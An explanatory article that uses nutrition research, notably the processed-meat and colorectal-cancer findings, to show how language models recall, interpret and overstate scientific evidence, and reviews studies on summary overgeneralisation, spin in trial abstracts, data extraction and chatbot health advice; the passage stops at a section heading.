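# Language models in specialised sciences: why they misread them, and whether fine-tuning or expert feedback helps

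## What understanding a specialised science involves

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. The best-known models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject. They are general-purpose models, trained on broad text and not specialised for one field. People still use them for advice on medicine, diet and other specialised sciences, where a fluent answer can omit an important condition or overstate what the research supports. Judging or improving such a model requires knowing what a good answer involves. That depends partly on how developers build these models and partly on how the science reaches its conclusions. Nutrition is a useful main example because nearly everyone asks about food and the research is harder to interpret than it looks.

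### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) gives the example of "high-protein diet", which might split into "high", "-protein" and "diet". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training.

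In pre-training, the first stage, developers gather an enormous quantity of text from websites, books and papers and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A p of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a p of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Making good predictions for a sentence that begins "Vegans should take a supplement of vitamin" requires parameters that encode something about nutrition, which is how facts get into the model. But the penalty works the same way on a cancer agency's verdict and on a newspaper's garbled account of it, so pre-training favours likely text, and favours true statements only so far as they are easier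 to predict.

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same arithmetic to train the model on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of example questions paired with good answers. They then train the model to increase a score called a reward. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward instead. Nutrition has few such checks. Only a specialist can judge whether a meal plan suits someone with kidney disease, and the people who compare answers for a general-purpose model need not be specialists. Developers can train the model further on text, example answers or expert judgements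 from a single field.

### Four abilities

Researchers dispute whether language models understand anything at all. Someone who has to decide whether to use one can leave that open and ask what the model does under test. In this practical sense, domain understanding consists of four abilities:

- recalling the field's facts, such as which foods supply vitamin B12
- interpreting its evidence, which means working out from a study what the researchers found, in whom, how large the effect was and what else might explain it
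- applying both to a new case, such as a week of meals for a vegan on dialysis
- reporting the result faithfully, with its conditions and doubts still attached

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may state the right fact about B12 when asked and then write a vegan meal plan that contains none. It may also weigh a study correctly when asked about it directly, but overstate the same study in a summary for the public.

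Exam scores mainly measure recall. Whoever writes a multiple-choice question has already chosen the fact that matters, removed the distractions and listed the possible answers. Marking requires a fixed answer key, so exam writers prefer settled matters to disputed ones. A candidate who answers with a single letter also cannot exaggerate. Some exams describe a patient, which tests a little application of knowledge, but the description usually contains exactly what the candidate needs.

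Several early studies tabulated by Belkhouribchia and Pen are good evidence that passing a dietitian exam does not guarantee a safe meal plan. In 2023 Sun and colleagues reported that a system built on ChatGPT passed such an exam, although its responses varied. In 2024 Hieronimus and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, draw up diets, and found many of them nutritionally inadequate, often because they lacked vitamin B12. Niszczota and colleagues asked ChatGPT for diets for people with food allergies; it left out the allergen in most cases but made some critical errors. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the studies differ too much to compare their scores, so they are not good evidence for any broader conclusion.

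### Why nutrition findings are hard to read

One famous finding illustrates most of the difficulties in the second ability, interpreting evidence. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified processed meat as a cause of colorectal (bowel) cancer (IARC, 2015). Processed meat is meat that has been salted, cured, smoked or otherwise preserved, such as ham, bacon and sausages. A working group of 22 experts considered more than 800 studies and concluded that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk by 18%. *Red and Processed Meat and Colorectal Cancer Incidence* (Chan, Lau and colleagues, 2011) reports the same figure from nine pooled studies, with a relative risk of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.28).

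No trial has assigned thousands of people to eat bacon or avoid it for decades and then counted the cancers. Chan and colleagues note that researchers consider such trials unfeasible, and *Dietary Fructose and Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* says the same of long controlled diet studies in general. The evidence is therefore observational, meaning that researchers record what people choose to eat and see who falls ill. But people with different diets also differ in other ways. In *Associations of food processing and dietary risk factors with colorectal cancer incidence*, Abar, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) followed 461,682 Americans and grouped them by how much ultra-processed food they ate (roughly, industrially made products such as packaged snacks and soft drinks). Among the fifth who ate the most, 29.6% had obesity, compared with 15.2% of the fifth who ate the least, and fewer called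 their health excellent.

A factor like this, linked to both the diet and the disease, is called a confounder. It can produce an association even when the food has no effect, or inflate a real one. Researchers adjust for confounders statistically, but only for those they measured. Chan and colleagues found that red and processed meat combined had a stronger association with colon cancer in studies that adjusted only for age and energy intake than in studies that adjusted for more factors. We would expect this if confounding produced part of the raw association.

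What people really ate is also uncertain. Abar and colleagues used a questionnaire about 124 foods and drinks, which participants filled in once, in 1995–96, and counted cancers until 2018. Someone who ticked yogurt may have meant plain or flavoured, which belong in different processing categories. The researchers checked the questionnaire against more detailed records using a coefficient that runs from 0 (severe misclassification) to 1 (little misclassification). For energy from ultra-processed food, the coefficient was 0.43 for men and 0.33 for women. They adopted a better measure, weight of food adjusted for total energy, for which it was 0.66 for both.

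Cancer also develops slowly, so some researchers instead study an earlier sign of it, known as a surrogate outcome. A paper by Wang and colleagues, which the American hospital group Mass General Brigham publicised, examines ultra-processed food and the precursors of early-onset colorectal cancer in women. Many precursors never turn into cancer, so a summary that replaces "precursors" with "cancer" changes the finding.

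Understanding a risk figure also requires knowing the dose and the population behind it. According to WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a page of questions and answers on the meat verdict, red meat might raise the risk by 17% per 100 grams eaten a day, if the association is causal at all. The figure for processed meat is almost the same, 18%, but for half that dose, 50 grams a day. Half of the 24 studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed came from North America, and only one from Asia and the Pacific contributed to the dose estimate for processed meat and colorectal cancer. WHO states that the data allowed no conclusion on whether the risk differs between groups of people.

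Expert verdicts also change. *Meat Consumption and Cancer Risk* describes a 1997 review for two cancer charities, which concluded that processed meat "possibly" raises the risk of colorectal cancer and red meat "probably" does. By 2007 the charities called the evidence on both "convincing", and they later moved red meat back to "probable", according to *Benefits and Risks Associated with Meat Consumption during Key Life Processes*. Official advice can change faster than the evidence. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 the US government began to recommend full-fat dairy, where earlier editions of its guidelines had recommended low-fat or fat-free. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, points out that the new edition encourages sources of saturated fat but keeps the old limit on saturated fat of 10% of calories. A physicians'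 group sued in August 2026 to have the guidelines withdrawn. A model's training text may contain all of these verdicts, and a correct answer has to include the date and country it applies to.

### From 18% to a lifetime risk

The 18% is a relative risk. It compares people who eat 50 grams a day with people who eat none, and it leaves out how common the disease is. An absolute risk is the chance that a person gets the disease at all. English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, converted one into the other for Australia. Call the average lifetime risk in the whole population L, the share of people who eat 50 grams a day p, and the risk among those who eat none r. If everybody belongs to one group or the other, then

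L = (1 − p) × r + p × 1.18 × r, which gives r = L / (1 + 0.18p).

English and Slevin used an L of 8.2% for Australians who live to 85 and assumed that a quarter of them (p) eat 50 grams a day. This gives a lifetime risk of 7.9% for people who eat none and 9.3% for people who eat 50 grams daily. They admit that a quarter is probably wrong, but other values of p hardly change the result.

SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the National Cancer Institute's statistics programme, puts the average lifetime risk in the United States at about 3.9%. The same method gives 3.7% and 4.4%. In Britain, the statistician David Spiegelhalter did a rougher calculation, quoted in Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015). He applied the 18% directly to an average of about 6 in 100 and got 7 in 100.

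| Population | Average lifetime risk | Eating none | Eating 50 g a day | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, to age 85 (English and Slevin) | 8.2% | 7.9% | 9.3% | 14 |
| United Kingdom (Full Fact) | about 6% | about 6% | about 7% | about 10 |
| United States (average from SEER) | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 7 |

The American figure of seven extra cases is uncertain, ranging from about four to about ten across Chan and colleagues' confidence interval. The conversion also assumes that people who eat processed meat differ in no other way that affects their risk, which English and Slevin call a strong assumption.

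### Three ways to misread it

Each of the following mistakes leaves the number 18 intact, so a question that tests only recall would not catch it.

One mistake is to make a causal claim stronger than the evidence supports. IARC concluded that processed meat causes bowel cancer, but "red meat causes bowel cancer" overstates its findings, because it found only limited evidence for red meat and could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. Establishing that something is a cause also doesn't establish how large its effect is. *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages* (Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin, 2025) used a deliberately conservative method and estimated that colorectal cancer risk increased by at least 7% across processed meat intakes up to 55 grams a day. It gave the association two stars, its label for a weak relationship or inconsistent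 evidence.

Newspapers made a related error in 2015, after IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco. The Daily Mail reported that bacon was as big a cancer threat as cigarettes. The groups reflect how sure experts are that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Cancer Research UK (2024) compares this to a list on which banana skins and cars appear together because both definitely cause accidents. According to estimates in Full Fact, smoking a pack of cigarettes a day raises the British lifetime risk of lung cancer from around 1 in 100 to more than 20 in 100.

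Another mistake is to apply the finding to the wrong dose or the wrong group. A model might warn someone who eats one 50-gram bacon sandwich a week of an 18% higher risk. That sandwich averages about 7 grams a day, and if risk rises in proportion to the amount eaten, the increase is under 3%, or roughly one extra case per 1,000 Americans over a lifetime. It would also be wrong to repeat the 18% to a patient who has already had bowel cancer, because WHO says the data allowed no conclusion about such people. Researchers call stating a finding more broadly than the study supports overgeneralisation. A reader might also stretch "processed meat" to "processed food", but Abar and colleagues found no association between total ultra-processed food and colorectal cancer, and found lower rates among people who ate more packaged bread and breakfast cereal.

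The last mistake is to read the relative risk as an absolute one. English and Slevin warned that many people would take the announcement to mean that eating processed meat gave them an 18% chance of bowel cancer. For an American who eats 50 grams a day, the figure is nearer 4.4%, so the misreading overstates the risk about fourfold. Correcting it requires a baseline risk, which the 18% does not include and which varies with country, sex and age. The Canadian Cancer Society's *Colorectal cancer statistics* give a lifetime risk of about 1 in 17 for men and 1 in 19 for women. For Australians who expect to live only to 65, English and Slevin calculated a risk of 2.9% without processed meat and 3.4% with it. A model that does not know who is asking can still answer faithfully if it states which baseline it used.

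## Testing whether a model reads research papers correctly

A model that gets the processed-meat finding wrong may never have learned it. Researchers can rule this out by including the paper in the model's input and asking for a summary or an appraisal. If the model still misstates the finding, the fault most likely lies in how it interprets or reports evidence, though it could instead lack background knowledge that the paper assumes.

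### Setting up the test

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models this way and collected 4,900 summaries. Anyone who wants to test a newer model can copy their procedure:

1. Choose the papers by a rule. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of four medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary ones, such as *Nature*. To these 200 abstracts they added 100 full-length clinical articles. A rule like this keeps testers from picking papers they expect a model to get wrong.
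2. Fix the prompt. They used three wordings: a plain request for a summary, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.
3. Code how broad the conclusions are, in the source and in the summary, using the same criteria for both.
4. Compare the model with people. Each of the 100 full articles had a matching summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for other doctors.
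5. Repeat the runs. They gave several models the same texts up to three times, and the results did not change significantly.

Coding is the hard part. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features that make a conclusion broader:

- A generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense. One paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
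- A recommendation. The authors of another paper wrote that their results supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them.

A text with at least one of these features counted as generalised. A model had overgeneralised if its summary was generalised and the source was not. Two people coded all the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing where they came from. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

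### How far the summaries overreached

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the number of extra generalised conclusions in each model's 100 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the models marked "older" in a first round that began in January 2024, and the others in March 2025. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
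|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B (older) | +31 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (older) | +30 | +36 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | +14 | +26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| Claude 2 (older) | −1 | – |

These are net figures. With the plain request, DeepSeek broadened 29 abstracts and narrowed 3, for a net of 26. The range in Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract, 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, is also net. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

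The comparison with human summaries produced the study's best-known number, an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which most readers will take for a ratio of frequencies, but the true ratio of frequencies must be smaller. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts were generalised, while 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them were. That is 3.25 times as many, but the odds ratio is (65/35) ÷ (20/80), or about 7.4.

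The 4.85 also covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the three of the ten models that the researchers ran on the full articles. The models' odds ratios against the human summaries, converted from the regression coefficients, vary widely. They are about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but they came from *Journal Watch*, which has expert authors and readers, so a university press office might have done worse.

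Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). For DeepSeek, it raised the excess from 26 to 67. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the excess fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Asking for step-by-step work made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Most people use these models through a website or an app, where they often can't change this setting.

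Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for LLaMA, and for ChatGPT-4o compared with the older GPT models, but ChatGPT-4.5 was even newer and did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers count ChatGPT-4.5 among six models whose summaries were significantly broader than the originals, but its p-value of 0.047 misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 they had set to allow for multiple comparisons. We would not infer from these results that models in general get worse over time, and all ten models tested are now several generations old.

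### Whether a generic sentence is an error

Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the source, without asking whether any conclusion was true or justified by the data. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Someone who asks about coffee and heart rhythm wants to know what coffee does, and a past-tense sentence about a group of volunteers answers a slightly different question. Scientists generalise too, and 108 of the 200 original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such conclusions can be justified and useful.

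The study's breakdown of overgeneralisations by type, given for the four older models, strengthens the objection. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the total equals the number of summaries that moved from the past tense to the present. This is expected, since generics are in the present tense by definition, but it means that, at least for these models, the headline count is in effect a count of tense changes. Shifts from description to recommendation were much rarer, at between 1 and 10 summaries in 200.

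Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that people accept generic claims on little evidence and keep believing them when they meet exceptions, whereas a single counterexample refutes a claim about "all women". In their experiment, people rated generic headlines about health research as slightly more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", but saw no difference between generic headlines and headlines in the past tense. If that holds for summaries, a model that changes "reduced" to "reduces" does little extra harm, because readers would generalise anyway. Keeping the past tense would not prevent this, so the summary would need to state explicitly how far the finding applies.

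A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026), compared how laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged them more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. So when a scientist uses a generic as shorthand for "in our trial, on average", a model summarising the paper for the public may treat it as a broad claim and repeat it to readers who are less likely than scientists to discount it.

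On balance, the objection gives reason to doubt the size of the numbers, but the worry behind them remains, because some summaries change much more than the tense. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. This was true at either of two weekly doses, and the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it called the drug safe although the conclusion it was summarising didn't mention safety. Anyone repeating the test should count omitted conditions like these separately from changes of tense.

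### Spin in trial abstracts

Judging a model's reading against the paper fails when the paper itself misleads. Researchers call it spin when a report makes a treatment look better than the results support. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. A good reader has to notice when the conclusion does not match the numbers.

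In one breast cancer trial, the disease progressed at nearly the same rate with treatment A as with treatment B. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that either treatment was better. The published abstract nonetheless concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" A. Researchers rewrote the abstract to remove the spin, stating instead that A "was not more effective".

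Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 such pairs of cancer abstracts and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Cancer clinicians and researchers had answered the same question in an earlier study. Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points and the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, and every model's ratings rose more than the experts' did. The rewritten abstracts sometimes included extra results, such as death rates, which gave a careful reader some reason to rate the two versions differently. But the experts saw the same extra results, and their ratings changed far less.

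When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the same models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet when rating the treatment, even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the experts were. This is a reporting gap, meaning that a model's judgement when asked directly does not carry over into its ordinary answer.

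Yun and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the model look for spin and then rate the treatment, in one prompt. This reduced the effect of spin from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model, always correctly, whether the abstract contained spin reduced the effect only to 1.94. It seems to help when the model has to identify the spin itself in the same answer.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin instead of a human expert, and the effect was smaller, at 1.99 points. Looking for spin first also helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. Plain-language summaries kept the spin in both experiments, but the evidence for this is weaker because three of the language models that spin had influenced judged the summaries, and no lay readers took part.

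Ajdovec and colleagues tested the narrower skill of judging whether a trial's reported outcome is the planned one. Researchers are supposed to name in advance a trial's primary outcome, the main thing they will measure. If they measure many things and later promote whichever looks best, chance alone can produce a success. Catching this outcome switching can take domain knowledge, such as knowing that HbA1c measures blood sugar control. A vote among three small models got 90% of 2,496 pairs of outcomes right, while answering "different" every time would have scored 79%.

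One recurring mistake was accepting a partial match, such as "pain" when the plan specified pain severity and range of motion in the knee. When the researchers told the models to reject partial matches, Llama 3 rejected too many true ones as well, recognising only 33% of them, down from 58%. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the work dates from 2024–25 and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

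### What newer models get right

Two studies published in 2026 report more favourable results. Both used newer models and asked them a detailed list of questions instead of making an open request for a summary.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares language models with specialists at appraising 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Three specialists appraised each paper using a questionnaire, and in November 2025 the researchers gave the same questionnaire to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller, cheaper model from each company. They then added each model to the expert panel and checked whether average agreement fell. It fell with both Gemini models but not with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

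"Match" is a strong word for this result. The researchers infer it from the lack of a significant difference across 24 papers, which is the same kind of inference as the breast cancer abstract's claim that treatment A was as good as treatment B. The measure also hides part of any disagreement between the model and the experts, because it averages over all six pairs in a panel of four, and only three of those pairs include the model. Still, the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference for the Gemini models, and on the multiple-choice questions GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts often enough to raise the panel's agreement significantly.

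Invented content was rare. In 75 long answers that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements about a paper. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two and GPT-5 Nano made seven, mostly by misunderstanding laboratory methods. Each model also added between 51 and 62 correct points that no expert had mentioned. The models were less reliable when asked to find contradictions within a paper. GPT-5 reported two that were not there, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one.

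Current models also rarely copy a number wrongly. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 18 papers about how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Some of the papers date from the 1980s. Using a prompt written by an expert, the models had to find the binding values and the conditions of each measurement, such as species and temperature. They reported the binding values correctly about 99% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best overall, with 95.7% of all values and conditions correct.

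The answer key came from a table in a 2006 review and contained several errors, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature. The researchers noticed them because nearly all the models' answers differed from the key in the same places. When a model's answer differs from the human one, a tester should therefore check the paper before marking the model wrong.

### What they still get wrong

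The models had more trouble identifying what a number refers to. Romanov and colleagues found that the models identified the biological preparation correctly in only 80.7% of cases. Binding measured on the isolated protein is not the same quantity as binding measured in a muscle fibre, so a correct number attributed to the wrong preparation is a wrong result. The hardest papers gave several values, described the method far from the table, or used terms that have since changed. Results on these papers were erratic, and on one of them GPT-5.5 scored 100% while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17%.

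Some errors depend on the length of the input. In the virus papers, a human reader had found 13 contradictions, for example between a table and the text. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the passages, tables and figures containing the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The models could evidently detect such contradictions but did not connect two places that were pages apart. Asking about one section at a time is therefore worthwhile when checking a long paper.

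Most of the points that the models left out were minor, but their omissions about method mattered more. When asked what limited a study, the models often failed to comment on whether the sample was large enough or to mention the country where the study took place, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors. These details determine whom a finding applies to, which is often the main question in nutrition research. The experts were an imperfect standard because they tended to name different limitations from one another, but together they identified a wider range than the models, which mostly repeated the same points.

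Only some models still mistake an association for a cause. One of the virus papers compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but had no data on whether any individual woman had been exposed to the virus. The two Gemini models judged that it met 8 and 10 of the 10 criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the models understood the paper but applied the criteria too generously. GPT-5 was about as strict as the experts.

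Answers also change from one run to the next. Across the seven models that Romanov and colleagues tested, 76.4% of the items were correct in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% varied. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% or less in the other four, so testing it only once could have been quite misleading.

This variation is a useful warning sign. In a second experiment, the models judged whether ten papers on brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory) had met 23 reporting standards. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the verdict of two human reviewers 93.2% of the time. When the runs split four to one, the majority answer matched in 65.0% of cases, and when they split three to two, it matched in 55.2%, barely better than chance. Combining the answers of five different models gave 93.3% agreement with the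 reviewers, compared with 89.2% for running one model five times. These figures exclude the cases on which the reviewers disagreed with each other, about a fifth of the total.

It is less clear whether the newest models still broaden claims when writing an ordinary summary. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this, and models are less likely to omit the sample, conditions and limitations when a questionnaire requires them. ChatGPT-5 gave high ratings to generics, which suggests that the tendency persists in models newer than those in the original test, but interpreting a sentence is a different task from writing a summary.

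The models' accuracy in these studies depended a good deal on the expert's questions. When Romanov and colleagues had the models write their own extraction prompts, accuracy fell for every model. GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than 32, partly because it did not run the web searches it was meant to base its prompt on. The largest average loss, 27.5 points, was in identifying the measurement method. The expert had expected this to be hard and had explained how to do it.

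In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, condense more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts into a sentence or so each. They compared the results with summaries by researchers and concluded that some of the models identified the important information as well as people did. But the models' sentences were harder to read and stayed closer to the wording of the abstract. Summarising abstracts is also a mild test, because an abstract is already a selection of the paper's main findings.

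Even the strongest models of late 2026 fell short on real research work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models on tasks from its own staff's work by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard. In the research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings. The tasks come from the study of AI, not from nutrition or medicine, and involve much more than reading, but they resemble what a specialist does with a pile of results that nobody has summarised yet.

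## Testing what a model says about food and diet

Without a research paper to work from, a model answers from what it learned in training, plus any web search results if the product runs a search. Researchers have tested such answers on nutrition with multiple-choice exams, questions from the public, diet plans and prescriptions for hospital patients. The results depend heavily on the type of test. In 2024, leading models answered about 90% of the questions on a dietitians' exam correctly. In 2026, newer models wrote 30 plans for feeding critically ill patients through a vein, and every plan contained a serious error.

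### Exams and questionnaires

*Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam* (Azimi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,050 multiple-choice questions for the exam that certifies dietitians in the United States. The researchers ran the full set five times with each of four prompts and marked the answers against a key, so the scores didn't depend on human judgement. With a plain prompt, the three models scored between 90% and 92%.

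Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 91.9% to 94.3% and Claude's from 90.0% to 92.3%, but lowered Gemini's from 90.8% to 88.8%. Adding relevant nutrition texts to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by less than one point and lowered the other two models' scores by about one point each. The best result, 94.5%, came from having GPT-4o reason through each question several times and taking its most common answer.

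Even with that setup, GPT-4o did much worse on hard questions. It got 0.4% of the easy questions wrong, 3% of the moderate ones, 6% of the difficult ones and 16% of the expert ones. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how the model would handle a complicated patient. In addition, 421 of the 1,050 questions concern food service and the management of food programmes rather than nutrition.

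A simpler test uses a questionnaire designed for the general public. *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge* (Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues, 2025) gave it to four chatbots in January 2024. Out of 88 points, ChatGPT-4 scored 82, ChatGPT-3.5 79, Microsoft Copilot 78 and Google Bard 70. In an earlier study, British dietetics students averaged 79.3 and students of English 67.7. But the questionnaire dates from 2016, so its questions and scoring rules may well have been in the models' training text, which would inflate their scores.

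By early 2024, models already recalled textbook nutrition about as well as dietetics students. Their scores were so close to the maximum that the same tests can barely distinguish between newer models.

### Questions from the public

The best-known test of free-form answers is an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Ten prompts were about nutrition, and the rest were about cancer, vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). They called an answer problematic if a lay person who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

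By this standard, 49.6% of the answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, as the publisher, BMJ Group, reported in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed prompts, which often had a single correct answer. Exams consist entirely of closed questions, which is probably one reason models do so well on them.

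The 49.6% comes from prompts that the researchers wrote to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsuitable advice. One of the researchers, Jeukendrup, defends this choice in *When AI gets health questions wrong*, arguing that real people also ask questions shaped by fear, headlines and prior beliefs. That justifies including such prompts, but it doesn't establish how often people ask them. BMJ Group acknowledges that the approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The figure is best read as the failure rate of early-2025 models on deliberately difficult prompts, and only 50 of the 250 answers were about nutrition.

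In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. They collected 192 questions from search trends, health forums and similar sources, and kept 58. In May 2026 they put each of these once to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 Thinking), Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Two nutrition physicians and three nutrition technicians rated the 290 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

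A majority of the raters judged 47 answers, or 16%, potentially harmful. The count ranged from 6 for DeepSeek to 14 for Doubao, but no difference between two chatbots was statistically significant. All 47 answers came from 14 of the 58 questions, and the raters flagged two in three of the answers to those 14.

The risky questions included which foods supply vitamin B12, whether seaweed is a good source of iodine or Brazil nuts of selenium, and what to eat in pregnancy or with kidney disease. Many of the flagged answers were largely correct. Zhou and colleagues describe them as combining correct general information with "unsafe ambiguity". The amount of selenium in Brazil nuts varies, so a recommended number of nuts does not provide a known dose. Numbness or tingling after someone turns vegan may be a sign that a lack of B12 is damaging the nerves, and an answer that explains this accurately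 is still unsafe if it doesn't tell the person to see a doctor. The models evidently had the relevant facts but left out a necessary qualification or warning.

The failure rates in the two studies, 50% and then 16% 15 months later, are not directly comparable, because the later study used newer models, gentler questions and a different definition of harm. Sourcing was poor in both studies. In the audit, the chatbots' references were on average only 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list for any prompt. In May 2026 the typical answer still met only one or two of four basic standards for online medical information (authorship, sources, disclosure and date).

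### When dietitians rated the answers above their colleagues'

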